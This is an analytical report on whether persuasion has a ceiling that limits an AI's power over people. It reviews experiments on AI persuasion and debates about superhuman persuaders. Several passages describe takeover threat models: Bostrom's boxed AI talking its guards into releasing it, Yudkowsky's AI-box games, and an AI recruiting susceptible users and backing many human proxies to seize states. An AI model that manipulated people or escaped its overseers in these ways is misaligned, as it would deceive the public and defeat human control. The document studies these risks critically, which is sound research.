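# Whether persuasion has a ceiling that limits an intelligent agent's power over people

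## What persuasion is, how it is measured and what a ceiling could mean

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. Advertisers, preachers, campaigners and friends all do it, and people have tried to measure it for more than a century. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by two economists (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), cites a 1912 study whose author placed classified advertisements for a mail-order business, each with its own code, so that he could count the replies each one drew.

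Chatbots that can hold a long conversation have raised the question of how much power over people an agent would gain if it persuaded far better than any human. Some people who are optimistic about the risks from AI expect it would gain little, because humans resist persuasion. Others answer that such an agent could talk to huge numbers of people, build long relationships, or focus on a few people who are easily swayed or well placed. Much of the argument depends on whether persuasion has a ceiling, a level of influence that more skill or intelligence cannot exceed. A limit on how far one conversation can move a person's opinion is very different from a limit on what a persuader can get done in the world.

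### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and payment

Researchers define persuasion differently. DellaVigna and Gentzkow count any message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, whether or not the message carries information. They exclude monetary incentives and outright coercion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Coercion works through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that the target could, at least in theory, resist.

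The same paper divides persuasion into two methods. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the quality or independence of a person's decision. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, offers a simpler test, in which a persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator skips that step by deceiving them. Simon treats the two as separate, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues count manipulation as a kind of persuasion. This report follows the wider usage because an agent that wanted power would have little reason to confine itself to honest argument. Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, and persuasion includes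 both manipulation and honest argument.

The line between the two is blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary cases. For instance, if manipulation must be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target will almost certainly notice them.

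Even if experiments showed that honest argument can move people only so far, they would leave open what a persuader could achieve by lying. An experiment that forbids deception, or merely never encourages it, tests a narrower skill than the one people worry about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of public policy, finance and health, therefore separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far its conversations change what people believe and do.

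Threats and money fall outside persuasion even when they arrive as text, so blackmail by e-mail is coercion and a bribe is payment. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) also classes manipulation as a form of power, distinct from persuasion (in the narrow sense), coercion and physical force. An agent can combine persuasion with threats and payment. *Paying and Persuading* (2025) takes a standard economic model, in which a sender influences a receiver only by controlling information, and lets the sender also hand over money. One of its questions is when the sender would strictly prefer to use both. A ceiling on persuasion would therefore not be a ceiling on influence as a whole, especially for an agent that could persuade one person to give it money and use that money to pay another.

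Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. It does not mean being able to persuade anyone of anything, just as a chess program that can beat every grandmaster can still lose from a hopeless position. To test for superhuman skill, researchers need human experts and a shared task. For one of the comparisons in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The canvassers had held a median of around 10,000 conversations in their careers. They normally work face to face, though, and typing prevents them from using some of their skills, so the result applies only to text-based dialogue.

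### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the recent evidence comes from experiments with a common design, which the largest of them illustrates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited British adults online and randomly assigned each one a political issue. Participants first rated their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in their own words.

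Participants were then randomly assigned either to a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should start out alike on average, in mood and stubbornness as well as in age and party. Right after the conversation, participants rated the same statements again.

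The effect of the conversation is the difference in average second rating between the group that had it and the control group. Researchers usually report it as a percentage-point shift. If the group that had the conversation ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the shift is 10 points. The first rating makes this estimate more precise, since the analysis can allow for where each person started. The control group is still necessary because people asked the same question twice may answer differently if they have thought about it in between or were careless the first time, and a before-and-after comparison would count those changes as persuasion.

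Studies differ in what the control group does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the control group also chats with an AI, but about fluoride, recycling or another neutral topic. Comparing the groups therefore excludes any effect of the chat itself, such as a good mood after a pleasant exchange. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the control group watched an unrelated video. A third group watched a video of a human advocate, so that the researchers could compare the chatbot with an existing way of persuading people.

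Some participants leave partway through. If people leave because the AI irritated them, those who remain will look more persuadable than people really are. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their analysis with each missing second rating replaced by that person's first rating, which assumes that the conversation did not change their view at all.

Persistence is the share of the original effect that researchers can still measure in a follow-up survey. An effect of 10 points on the first day and 5 points a month later has a one-month persistence of 50%. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after one month, and Chen and colleagues did so after five weeks. A persistence figure means little without the interval, because the effect may keep declining after the follow-up.

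An easier method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems to them. Chen and colleagues warn against it, arguing that perceived persuasiveness rarely corresponds to the change a message produces.

We can't tell from any of this whether anyone would have had the conversation outside the study. Participants are paid to turn up, so the study design determines exposure (whether, how often and for how long a persuader has someone's attention). Google DeepMind (2026) similarly cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting, such as its own manipulation experiments, does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

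### Reading an effect size

An average shift of 10 points can result from very different changes in opinion. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a persuader. Each of them might move 10 points, for example from 40 to 50. Or 900 might not move while the other 100 go from complete disagreement to complete agreement, a change of 100 points each. The average is 10 in both cases, and also if half the people move 30 points towards the persuader's view and the other half move 10 points away from it. The first outcome would satisfy a persuader who wants a slightly friendlier public, but one who wants a hundred committed followers needs the second.

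The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Comparing the full spread of answers helps, since a hundred sudden converts would produce a cluster of answers near 100 that the control group lacks. Some ambiguity remains because each person either has the conversation or doesn't, so nobody can directly observe its effect on a single person.

The average shift in points also doesn't determine how many votes change. Suppose people vote for a proposal when they rate it above 50 out of 100. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, every vote changes. If everyone moves from 20 to 30, none do. If a tenth of the group moves from 0 to 100 and the rest stay put, the average still rises by 10 points, but only a tenth of the votes change. Chen and colleagues score the same answers both ways, as an average on a five-point agreement scale and as the share of people who express any support. Someone who goes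 from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" raises the average but not the share.

Economists often prefer a third measure, the persuasion rate, which estimates how many of those who received a message and were not already doing what it asks went on to do it. In the version that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use,

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / [(e_T − e_C) × (1 − y_0)]

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y_0 is the share who would have acted with no message. In their invented example, a mailing raises election turnout by 1 percentage point. If the mailing reached only 10% of the treatment group, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. The same campaign can look weak or strong depending on the denominator. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*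 argues that the usual calculation often overstates the true rate, which the paper defines as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it.

Researchers usually compare results from different scales by converting them to standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how widely answers spread. If half of a group answers 30 and half answers 70, the average is 50, everyone is 20 points from it, and the SD is 20. A shift of 10 points is then half an SD, which counts as equal in size to a shift of half a point on a five-point scale where the SD is 1. But an effect's size in SDs also depends on how much people agreed with one another beforehand. If the answers had been 45 and 55, the SD would be 5, and the same 10-point shift would be two SDs, which is four times as large.

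### From skill to leverage

Leverage is what a persuader can get done through the people it has influenced, and it depends on more than persuasive skill. Chen and colleagues borrow a two-step account from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it. The Communication Initiative describes an older scheme by the social psychologist William McGuire, which divides the processing of a message into twelve steps, beginning with exposure and attention. To account for power, the chain of steps must also cover what people do after they accept a message and what their actions achieve. The table gives an example of this longer chain, with invented figures.

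| Link in the chain | Invented value | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 5% | 50,000 |
| Share of those who change their minds | 10% | 5,000 |
| Share of changes that last | 50% | 2,500 |
| Share who then act | 4% | 100 |
| What those people can do | depends on who they are | 100 |

Because the links multiply, a small value for any one of them holds down the result. If nothing else changed, a persuader who changed the mind of every person who engaged would raise the last number from 100 to 1,000, as would a persuader with no extra skill who reached ten million people. The final link differs from the others because it is not a share of anything. A hundred people who sign a petition may achieve nothing, while one of them who can authorise bank transfers might matter more than all the rest.

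This model is crude, and its links are unlikely to be independent. A more skilful persuader would probably also hold people's attention better and leave a more durable impression. But the people who choose to engage may be those who already agree, which leaves fewer minds to change. An agent that can tell who is likely to be receptive, or who has access to something it wants, can also target those people, so it is not limited to the average value of any link.

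### Four possible ceilings

A ceiling could sit at several points along this chain. Experiments come closest to testing a ceiling on the effect of a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits of this kind, and they separately list the difficulty of getting people to sit through long political discussions. That difficulty limits exposure, and it would remain even if one conversation could change anybody's mind.

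Some apparent ceilings come from the measurement scale. A person who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up only 10 points, however good the persuader is. To avoid this, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support for one part of their study. A real ceiling also differs from diminishing returns. If each improvement in skill brings a smaller gain than the last, the total may level off, or it may keep rising slowly for a long time. A ceiling on the average shift also doesn't imply the same ceiling for every individual, as the example of the hundred converts above shows.

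Lasting change could have its own ceiling, which cannot be worked out from the effect of one conversation alone. Suppose a conversation can never add more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, a person has one every month, and half of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The total after each conversation can then approach 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20 points, but not exceed it. If 90% survives each month, the limit is 100 points, the entire scale, even though the cap on each conversation is the same. Whether people accumulate influence this way is an empirical question, and assuming that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first favours the persuader. A conversation might also change someone's mind dramatically but have no effect left by the following week.

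A ceiling on action would limit how many people a persuader can get to do something, or how demanding that thing can be. Someone may be fully convinced of a cause and still do nothing for it. A persuader can also get action without changing any opinions, by finding people who already agree and asking them for help, or by convincing a loyal employee that a fraudulent request comes from the boss. Researchers therefore measure behaviour separately from opinion, for example by recording whether participants sign a real petition or give money to charity.

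Finally, leverage might have a ceiling. A bank that requires two officers to approve each transfer limits what a persuader can do with one of them, even if that officer is completely won over. This limit comes from the institution and would hold even if human minds offered no resistance. But low ceilings on conversation and action do not guarantee a low ceiling on leverage. If only one person in 10,000 would do what the persuader asks, an agent in contact with 100 million people would still have 10,000 helpers, and an agent looking for one particular administrator's password would need only one helper.

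## The case that people are too hard to persuade for skill to matter much

Some optimists think a more skilful persuader would gain little because people are good at resisting attempts to mislead them. Others accept that an AI can persuade the people who listen to it, but think hardly anyone will listen. These arguments often appear together, but they rest on different evidence, so a finding can weaken one without weakening the other.

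### Why a gullible species would have stopped listening

Dan Sperber and six colleagues made the psychological argument in their 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*. People depend heavily on what others tell them, since nobody can find out everything first-hand, but speakers often gain by misleading. If listeners believed everything they heard, lies would multiply until listening did more harm than good. Natural selection would then favour people who ignored what others said, and once nobody listened, nobody would have a reason to speak. Since people still talk to each other constantly, Sperber and his colleagues conclude that listeners must be able to tell honest messages from misleading ones well enough to benefit, on average, from listening.

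Sperber and his colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the habits by which people check sources and claims before accepting them. People consider whether a speaker is competent and means well, and they compare the claim with what they already believe. If the two clash, they want a trusted speaker or a good argument before they change their minds. This doesn't require constant suspicion. Sperber and his colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but still keep an eye out.

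Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the six, built a larger case on this idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. Mercier argues that humans became open to more kinds of message only as they got better at checking them, much as an omnivore has to be both more curious and more careful about food than an animal that eats only one kind. He thinks people therefore become more stubborn when their more sophisticated checks fail. This reverses the common view that people are gullible by default and that scepticism is a later layer, which tiredness or clever rhetoric can strip away. If he is right, a persuader who exhausts or confuses people makes them harder to persuade.

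Mercier argues that even propagandists and demagogues mostly succeed by voicing what their audience already believes or wants, and lose influence when they stray too far from it. A 2015 study of Nazi radio by Maja Adena and colleagues partly supports him. They found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak. But they also found that radio helped the Nazis recruit party members and incited ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. So even if Mercier is right that propaganda rarely converts anyone, a propagandist can still do enormous damage by rousing people who half agree.

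Mercier also has to explain why false beliefs are so common, and part of his explanation is that many of them do the believer no harm. Large numbers of Americans said they believed the "Pizzagate" rumour, which placed a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria. Hardly any of them did more than leave the restaurant a bad review, although one man turned up with a gun. Mercier thinks people are most careful about claims that could hurt them if they acted on them.

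If this theory is right, persuasion should be easy when a message is welcome or accepting it takes little sacrifice, and extra skill should add very little when the persuader wants a large sacrifice that the listener has reason to refuse. If controlled comparisons showed ordinary people giving in to large, unwelcome requests more often as AI models improved, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Experiments in which a chatbot shifts opinions on tax policy are much weaker evidence, because vigilance is supposed to let good arguments through.

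### Whether vigilance works on a speaker that isn't human

McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, applies the theory to AI in *Sophistry on Steroids?*. He suggests that there may be limits on how persuadable humans are that no future technology is likely to remove. He admits that he doesn't fully argue for this, and the experiments he surveys only cover models up to the GPT-4 generation, which were about as persuasive as people. He does worry that a few powerful actors could use AI to produce so much persuasive content that they dominate public argument.

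One objection is that vigilance evolved to deal with human speakers. A liar in a small community risked his reputation and had to keep his story consistent because his neighbours talked to each other. A chatbot can tell a million people different things in private. Fluency and wide knowledge are decent evidence of competence in a human, but a chatbot shows both whether or not what it says is true. The evolutionary argument also shows only that listening to others was beneficial on average under past conditions. Vigilance could still fail against new kinds of persuasion, just as new pathogens still kill people even though immune systems evolved under constant attack.

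*Misinformation Reloaded?*, a 2023 paper by Mercier, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, argues that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. But the paper is mainly about the supply of false content, which is a different problem from an agent that persuades better than any human in conversation. Mercier's view of such an agent therefore has to be inferred from his book. He would probably say that people can compare a claim with their existing beliefs whoever makes it, and that they fall back on those beliefs when they can't judge the source. He could add that print and television also removed many of the cues people use face to face, without making their audiences helpless.

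This reply works better for unwelcome claims than for unfamiliar ones. Someone who knows little about a subject has few beliefs to check a claim against, and a persuader can choose true facts that all point the same way. Simon reports that models that put more facts in their answers were more persuasive. This fits the theory, under which people respond to evidence, but it also favors any persuader who can produce evidence faster than people can examine it. People also don't necessarily treat an AI with the suspicion they would show a stranger. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) observes that participants in experiments treat AI as a trusted source by default, though he doubts that AI persuasion has achieved much outside experiments.

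### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much more specific forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They call this their median outcome, and say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

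*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) repeats an earlier prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". It argues that few real-world tasks resemble chess, in which huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage. In forecasting, it argues, some error is irreducible, so trained teams with simple tools can already get close to the best possible accuracy. The equivalent claim about persuasion would be that the listener's resistance limits humans and machines alike.

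The words about self-interest make the prediction much narrower. A chatbot that wins a voter over to a new policy or persuades a smoker to quit doesn't refute it, but one that talks people into handing their savings to a swindler might, if it does so clearly better than a trained human. People are likely to be most vigilant about requests that go against their interests, which include some that an agent seeking power would most want to make. The prediction is also consistent with AI matching the best human con artists, who already persuade some people to ruin themselves.

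It is less clear what counts as self-interest. The victim of an investment fraud acts against his real interests while believing he is about to get rich. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is bold if they mean real interests, because deception is an obvious way to get people to harm themselves. It is safer if they mean interests as the person sees them, but then it leaves out most fraud. An agent also may not need anyone to act against their interests in either sense. For example, an engineer who gives an AI system wider access because it saves him an hour a day is helping himself, at least in the short run.

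The essay *ai is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, claims that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites a debate experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans most of the time. But the human debaters had no special training, and the experiment measured only agreement. The essay also cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These acts are gravely against self-interest, but we can't tell from individual cases whether a chatbot had more influence than a trained human would have had, and it is often hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

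*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of AI against trained humans. It compared AI systems with a range of human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Tadepalli reports that the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. The AI systems also got people to give more real money to charity. At least for text conversations, these results would refute Narayanan and Kapoor if they had predicted that AI would not beat trained humans at persuasion in general.

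The result is less direct evidence for or against their prediction. Donors give up money, but they often think it well spent, and few would say they had harmed themselves. A closer test would pay participants for correct answers, then have AI systems and trained humans compete to talk them into wrong ones. Even this test would involve small sums, because no ethical experiment can try to talk people out of their savings. Evidence on whether the prediction holds for large stakes may therefore have to come from records of fraud and other real cases, where nobody controls the comparison.

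It is also unclear what counts as a human persuader. When the blogger Scott Alexander objected that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be anywhere near the maximum at tasks like forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, and is not fixed by biology. *ai is not normal technology* objects that this guarantees that the human side of the comparison wins, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in humans. The objection is fair if the human may use a frontier model. But the original prediction mentions only "simple automated tools", and if humans are limited to those, the prediction could still prove false.

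### Attention and settled views

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but expects these systems to have limited influence, even if they are better than any human at changing the minds of people who talk to them. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future and to restrict good uses as well as bad ones, since even a chatbot that could talk people out of a conspiracy theory would have to reach them first.

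Only the point about settled views overlaps with Mercier's. Experiments avoid the attention problem by recruiting people who have agreed to take part, whereas a political canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Tadepalli also suspects that people willing to take part in experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

He cites one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message and got replies from only 1.7% of the people it targeted. Even a perfect persuader could have won over only 17 of every 1,000 people targeted, though that is still ten times as many as a chatbot that convinced a tenth of those who replied. The campaign also reported that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is only two or three people per thousand targeted, which does little for a campaign that needs a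 majority but might be enough for an agent looking for a handful of devoted helpers.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint that has not been peer reviewed, extends the argument to public opinion as a whole. It predicts that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform them, that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that lasting change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult. This is in line with minimal effects, the finding that campaigns and mass media usually change few people's political choices. The preprint makes two exceptions. AI makes monitoring and content production easier for actors who previously lacked the capacity, and states that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the technology. The second exception is important because a government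 that shapes the systems people already consult has much less trouble getting their attention.

If attention is the main constraint, persuasion should have large effects when researchers pay people to listen and small ones when persuaders have to find their own audience, and better models should do little to close the gap. A field trial would refute this if AI systems of different skill approached the same kinds of people uninvited, and the more skilful ones changed far more minds across everyone they approached. AI beating expert canvassers in an experiment that pays people to listen is not evidence against it.

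Such a result might occur because skill helps to win attention as well as agreement. An agent that is funny, useful or comforting gives people a reason to keep talking to it. Simon's argument is most convincing for political messages that arrive uninvited, and weaker for a system that people choose to consult about their work, health or relationships. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that most observers were surprised by the spread of AI companions and by cases of "AI psychosis" linked to chatbots that flatter their users. They add that the election manipulation many people had predicted did not happen.

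## The case that persuasive skill could bring decisive power

People who expect persuasion to give an AI great power make two arguments. Some think the ceiling is high, so an agent much cleverer than any human could talk people into things that no human could. Others think the ceiling doesn't need to be high, because human persuaders have already gained enormous power, and an agent about as good as them could talk to more people for longer. If experiments showed that AI can't beat the best human persuaders, the first argument would fail but the second might still hold.

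### Bostrom's social manipulation "superpower"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the first argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six tasks that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls sufficient skill at any one of them a superpower. According to *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system could therefore be a better persuader than any living human and still fall well short of a superpower in social manipulation.

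Bostrom thinks people underestimate this possibility because they picture a very clever machine as a nerd who is good at mathematics and hopeless with people. An AI that could improve its own intelligence could also give itself whatever social skills it lacked. He adds that the gap between such a system and an ordinary person might be more like the gap between a person and a beetle than the gap between a genius and an ordinary person.

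These are reasons to expect great skill, but they don't show that people would give in to it. Humans have power over beetles because humans can trap and poison them, not because humans can change their minds. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading-group guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He points out that most of the growth in our ancestors' brains happened before humans appeared and had no spectacular effect on their power. Bostrom expects the machine's relation to us to be like a man's to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's to a mouse.

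The LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor answers doubts of this kind with the history of chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. This history is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what machines will never do, but a weaker reason to expect that people will be easy to persuade. A chess player can't win by walking away from the board, but someone who doesn't want to reveal a password can stop talking.

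In Bostrom's own takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, then acts openly. During the secret phase, it might persuade its guards to connect it to the internet, or it might hack its way out. It then needs to affect the physical world, which it could do by taking over robots, buying services or persuading people to act as its "legs and hands". Hacking or money could replace persuasion at every step, so the scenario is not evidence for a high ceiling on persuasion.

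The persuasive feats that Bostrom imagines also differ widely in difficulty. In one story, which he credits to the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI designs strands of DNA and e-mails the designs to laboratories that make DNA to order. It then has to get one person to mix the delivered vials, through payment, blackmail or deception. Bostrom says that this step takes only human-level skill, since people talk gullible strangers into following simple instructions every day. Elsewhere in the book, a power with a huge technological lead runs a propaganda campaign so effective that most people in rival countries agree to disarm. That campaign could work only if the ceiling on mass persuasion were very high, whereas the DNA plan needs little persuasion, but only because the AI has superhuman skill in biology.

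### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky tried to test the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could persuade a human who was determined to resist. People often told him that a dangerous AI could be safely contained in a sealed computer that only let it exchange text with its makers. When he replied that the AI would persuade its makers to let it out, some of these people said they couldn't imagine anything that would change their own minds.

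He therefore offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, had sole power to release it, and they typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky paid him $10. After two games, Yudkowsky wrote down a fuller set of rules. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and a release by accident or through a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by simply refusing or dropping out of character. The AI player decides what is true inside the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that he has supplied one. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky says he had already followed the AI player's rules in the first two games.

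He won both of them, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, when the stake was $20. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games against people who offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method is that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

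Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are impressive for a human who had two hours and could only type. At least one of the losers had said beforehand that he couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to make him open the box, so the games are evidence that people overrate their own resistance. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper's account of losing a later game to someone else, suggests that Yudkowsky wasn't uniquely gifted at this.

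It is hard to conclude much more, because nobody outside the games has seen the transcripts. Yudkowsky kept them secret so that readers couldn't convince themselves they would have resisted. That is a reasonable worry, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether he won with arguments a real AI could use. For example, he might have convinced a gatekeeper to lose because a surprising result would make the public take AI risk more seriously, which wouldn't justify releasing a dangerous AI.

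The players were also far from typical. For the early games, Yudkowsky accepted only people who advocated boxes as a safety measure and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. They sound like a difficult audience, but unlike most people, they had thought about superintelligence enough to find his arguments interesting. The later players were merely curious and had much more money at stake, and he lost to two of the three. Even if the five players had been a random sample of the population, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

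Another reason not to treat the games as a test of how much power persuasion brings is that each involves only one conversation with one person. The rules give that person complete authority over the AI's release and forbid him to consult anyone, whereas a real laboratory could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI has to win over a committee, but said he didn't have time to run it.

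### Time, trust and small advantages

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, accepts much of what the optimists believe. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, she agrees that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in a short conversation with someone they don't trust. She notes that political canvassing seems to have small effects, and that attempts to develop extreme forms of manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success.

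But she thinks short conversations are a poor way to judge how much influence an AI could have. Friends and partners probably influence people much more than strangers do, but even a charismatic person has time to be close to only a handful of others. An AI could spend hours a day with each of millions of people. It also wouldn't need to change anyone permanently in a single conversation. If people trusted it more than other sources and came back before the effect wore off, it could keep renewing its influence.

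Barnes defines three systems that would matter and asks whether each could exist at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She assumes someone spends about $100 million on the problem on top of general progress in AI.

| System | What it does to about half the people who use it | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it above other sources for at least a few days, even after a warning that it may lie | 15% |
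| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

She calls these numbers "very made-up". The definitions are more useful, because they describe influence that no single-conversation experiment would detect. The assistant, for example, earns trust by being right about things its user can check, and then has influence over what the user believes about things they can't.

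Barnes also explains why developers might find persuasion easier to train than long-range planning. A conversation is short, and its effect is easy to measure by asking people what they think afterwards. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. She admits that people's answers straight after a conversation are a poor guide to what they will believe or do later, so a system trained on them might get very good at changing those answers without having the same effect on later beliefs or behaviour.

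Barnes's essay supports a more limited conclusion than Bostrom's book does. She mainly worries about governments, companies and movements that use AI to fix people's beliefs in place, which could make dictatorships more stable or split societies into groups that can't cooperate. She guesses that this threat is about a tenth as large as the standard one, that an AI will pursue goals its developers never intended. She sees manipulation as just one of the tools an AI could use to gain power once it can plan better than humans.

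Even small advantages in persuasion could add up across a society. Suppose each member of a movement recruits one replacement before losing interest, so the movement stays the same size. If AI raised the number of recruits per member by 10%, the movement would be almost seven times as large after 20 rounds of recruitment. If every movement used equally good tools, though, most of them might end up roughly where they started. Any gain would also go to whoever controls the AI, and an AI acting for itself would benefit only if it controlled the movement.

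### The argument from historical leaders

A supporter of the second view makes a more direct argument on LessWrong. People such as Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler took control of states with only human abilities, largely by getting other people to follow them. An AI slightly better than they were should therefore be able to do the same through a human proxy.

The AI could help many ambitious people at once, putting more effort into those who made progress and dropping those who failed. Recruits might not be hard to find, since some users with delusions linked to chatbots already act on a chatbot's behalf. A successful proxy would have the powers of a dictator, who can order a country to build power stations, factories and weapons, as Stalin did to get his atomic bomb. That might be enough power for an AI that needed people only until it had machines to replace them.

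Sceptics reply that these leaders were lucky. Many equally determined revolutionaries died in exile, and Lenin might have too if the First World War hadn't wrecked the Russian state. A computer with a security flaw also stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, whereas in a society, rivals, officials and voters notice when somebody is gaining power and try to stop them.

Supporters argue that an agent could rely less on luck by backing many proxies. If each proxy had a 1% chance of taking power somewhere and the chances were independent, an agent with 100 proxies would have a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. The chances wouldn't be independent, because a calm decade would be bad for all the proxies and the exposure of one would help governments find the rest. Still, an AI could wait for a crisis or try to cause one, as Lenin did. Supporters also point out that dictators are much more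 openly hungry for power than most people, which suggests that pursuing power helps. It does, but it doesn't make success likely. If a country has 5,000 people this ambitious and one of them becomes dictator, ambition greatly raised their chances, but only to 1 in 5,000.

Force also helped these leaders take power. Napoleon's soldiers drove legislators out of their chamber in 1799, and Lenin's supporters took the capital with guns. Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and his followers used violence throughout his rise. These leaders had to persuade the people who carried the guns, so the cases show how much power a persuader can gain when his followers are willing to use force, but they don't show that persuasion alone would be enough.

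A harder problem for the argument is that a proxy may stop following the AI's advice after winning power. In January 1933 the German politician Franz von Papen helped persuade President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, expecting to control Hitler himself. Within 18 months Hitler had pushed him aside. An AI that raised an ambitious person to power would face the same danger, since its proxy would then have an army and much less need for advice. It could try to stay indispensable, perhaps by running the new ruler's surveillance and administration. But it would have to keep influencing someone unusually suspicious and keen on power, so being slightly better than human persuaders might not be enough.

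History does make it difficult to claim that human-level persuasion can never lead to enormous power. How often an agent could achieve this on purpose, and keep the result, depends on facts that historical examples can't settle. The two camps disagree about these questions:

1. Is there a limit to persuasion that no amount of intelligence could overcome?
2. How far can one conversation with an AI change someone's opinion, and does the change last?
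3. Does knowing a lot about a person make them much easier to persuade?
4. Do people abandon false beliefs when someone corrects them?
5. How often do people act on opinions that a persuader has changed?
6. Can a persuader reach enough people who haven't asked to listen, and at what cost?
7. How much can cults and controlling relationships get people to do?
8. Do months of talking to an AI companion or assistant give it more influence than a single conversation?
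9. Could a few susceptible or well-placed people give an agent all the help it needs?
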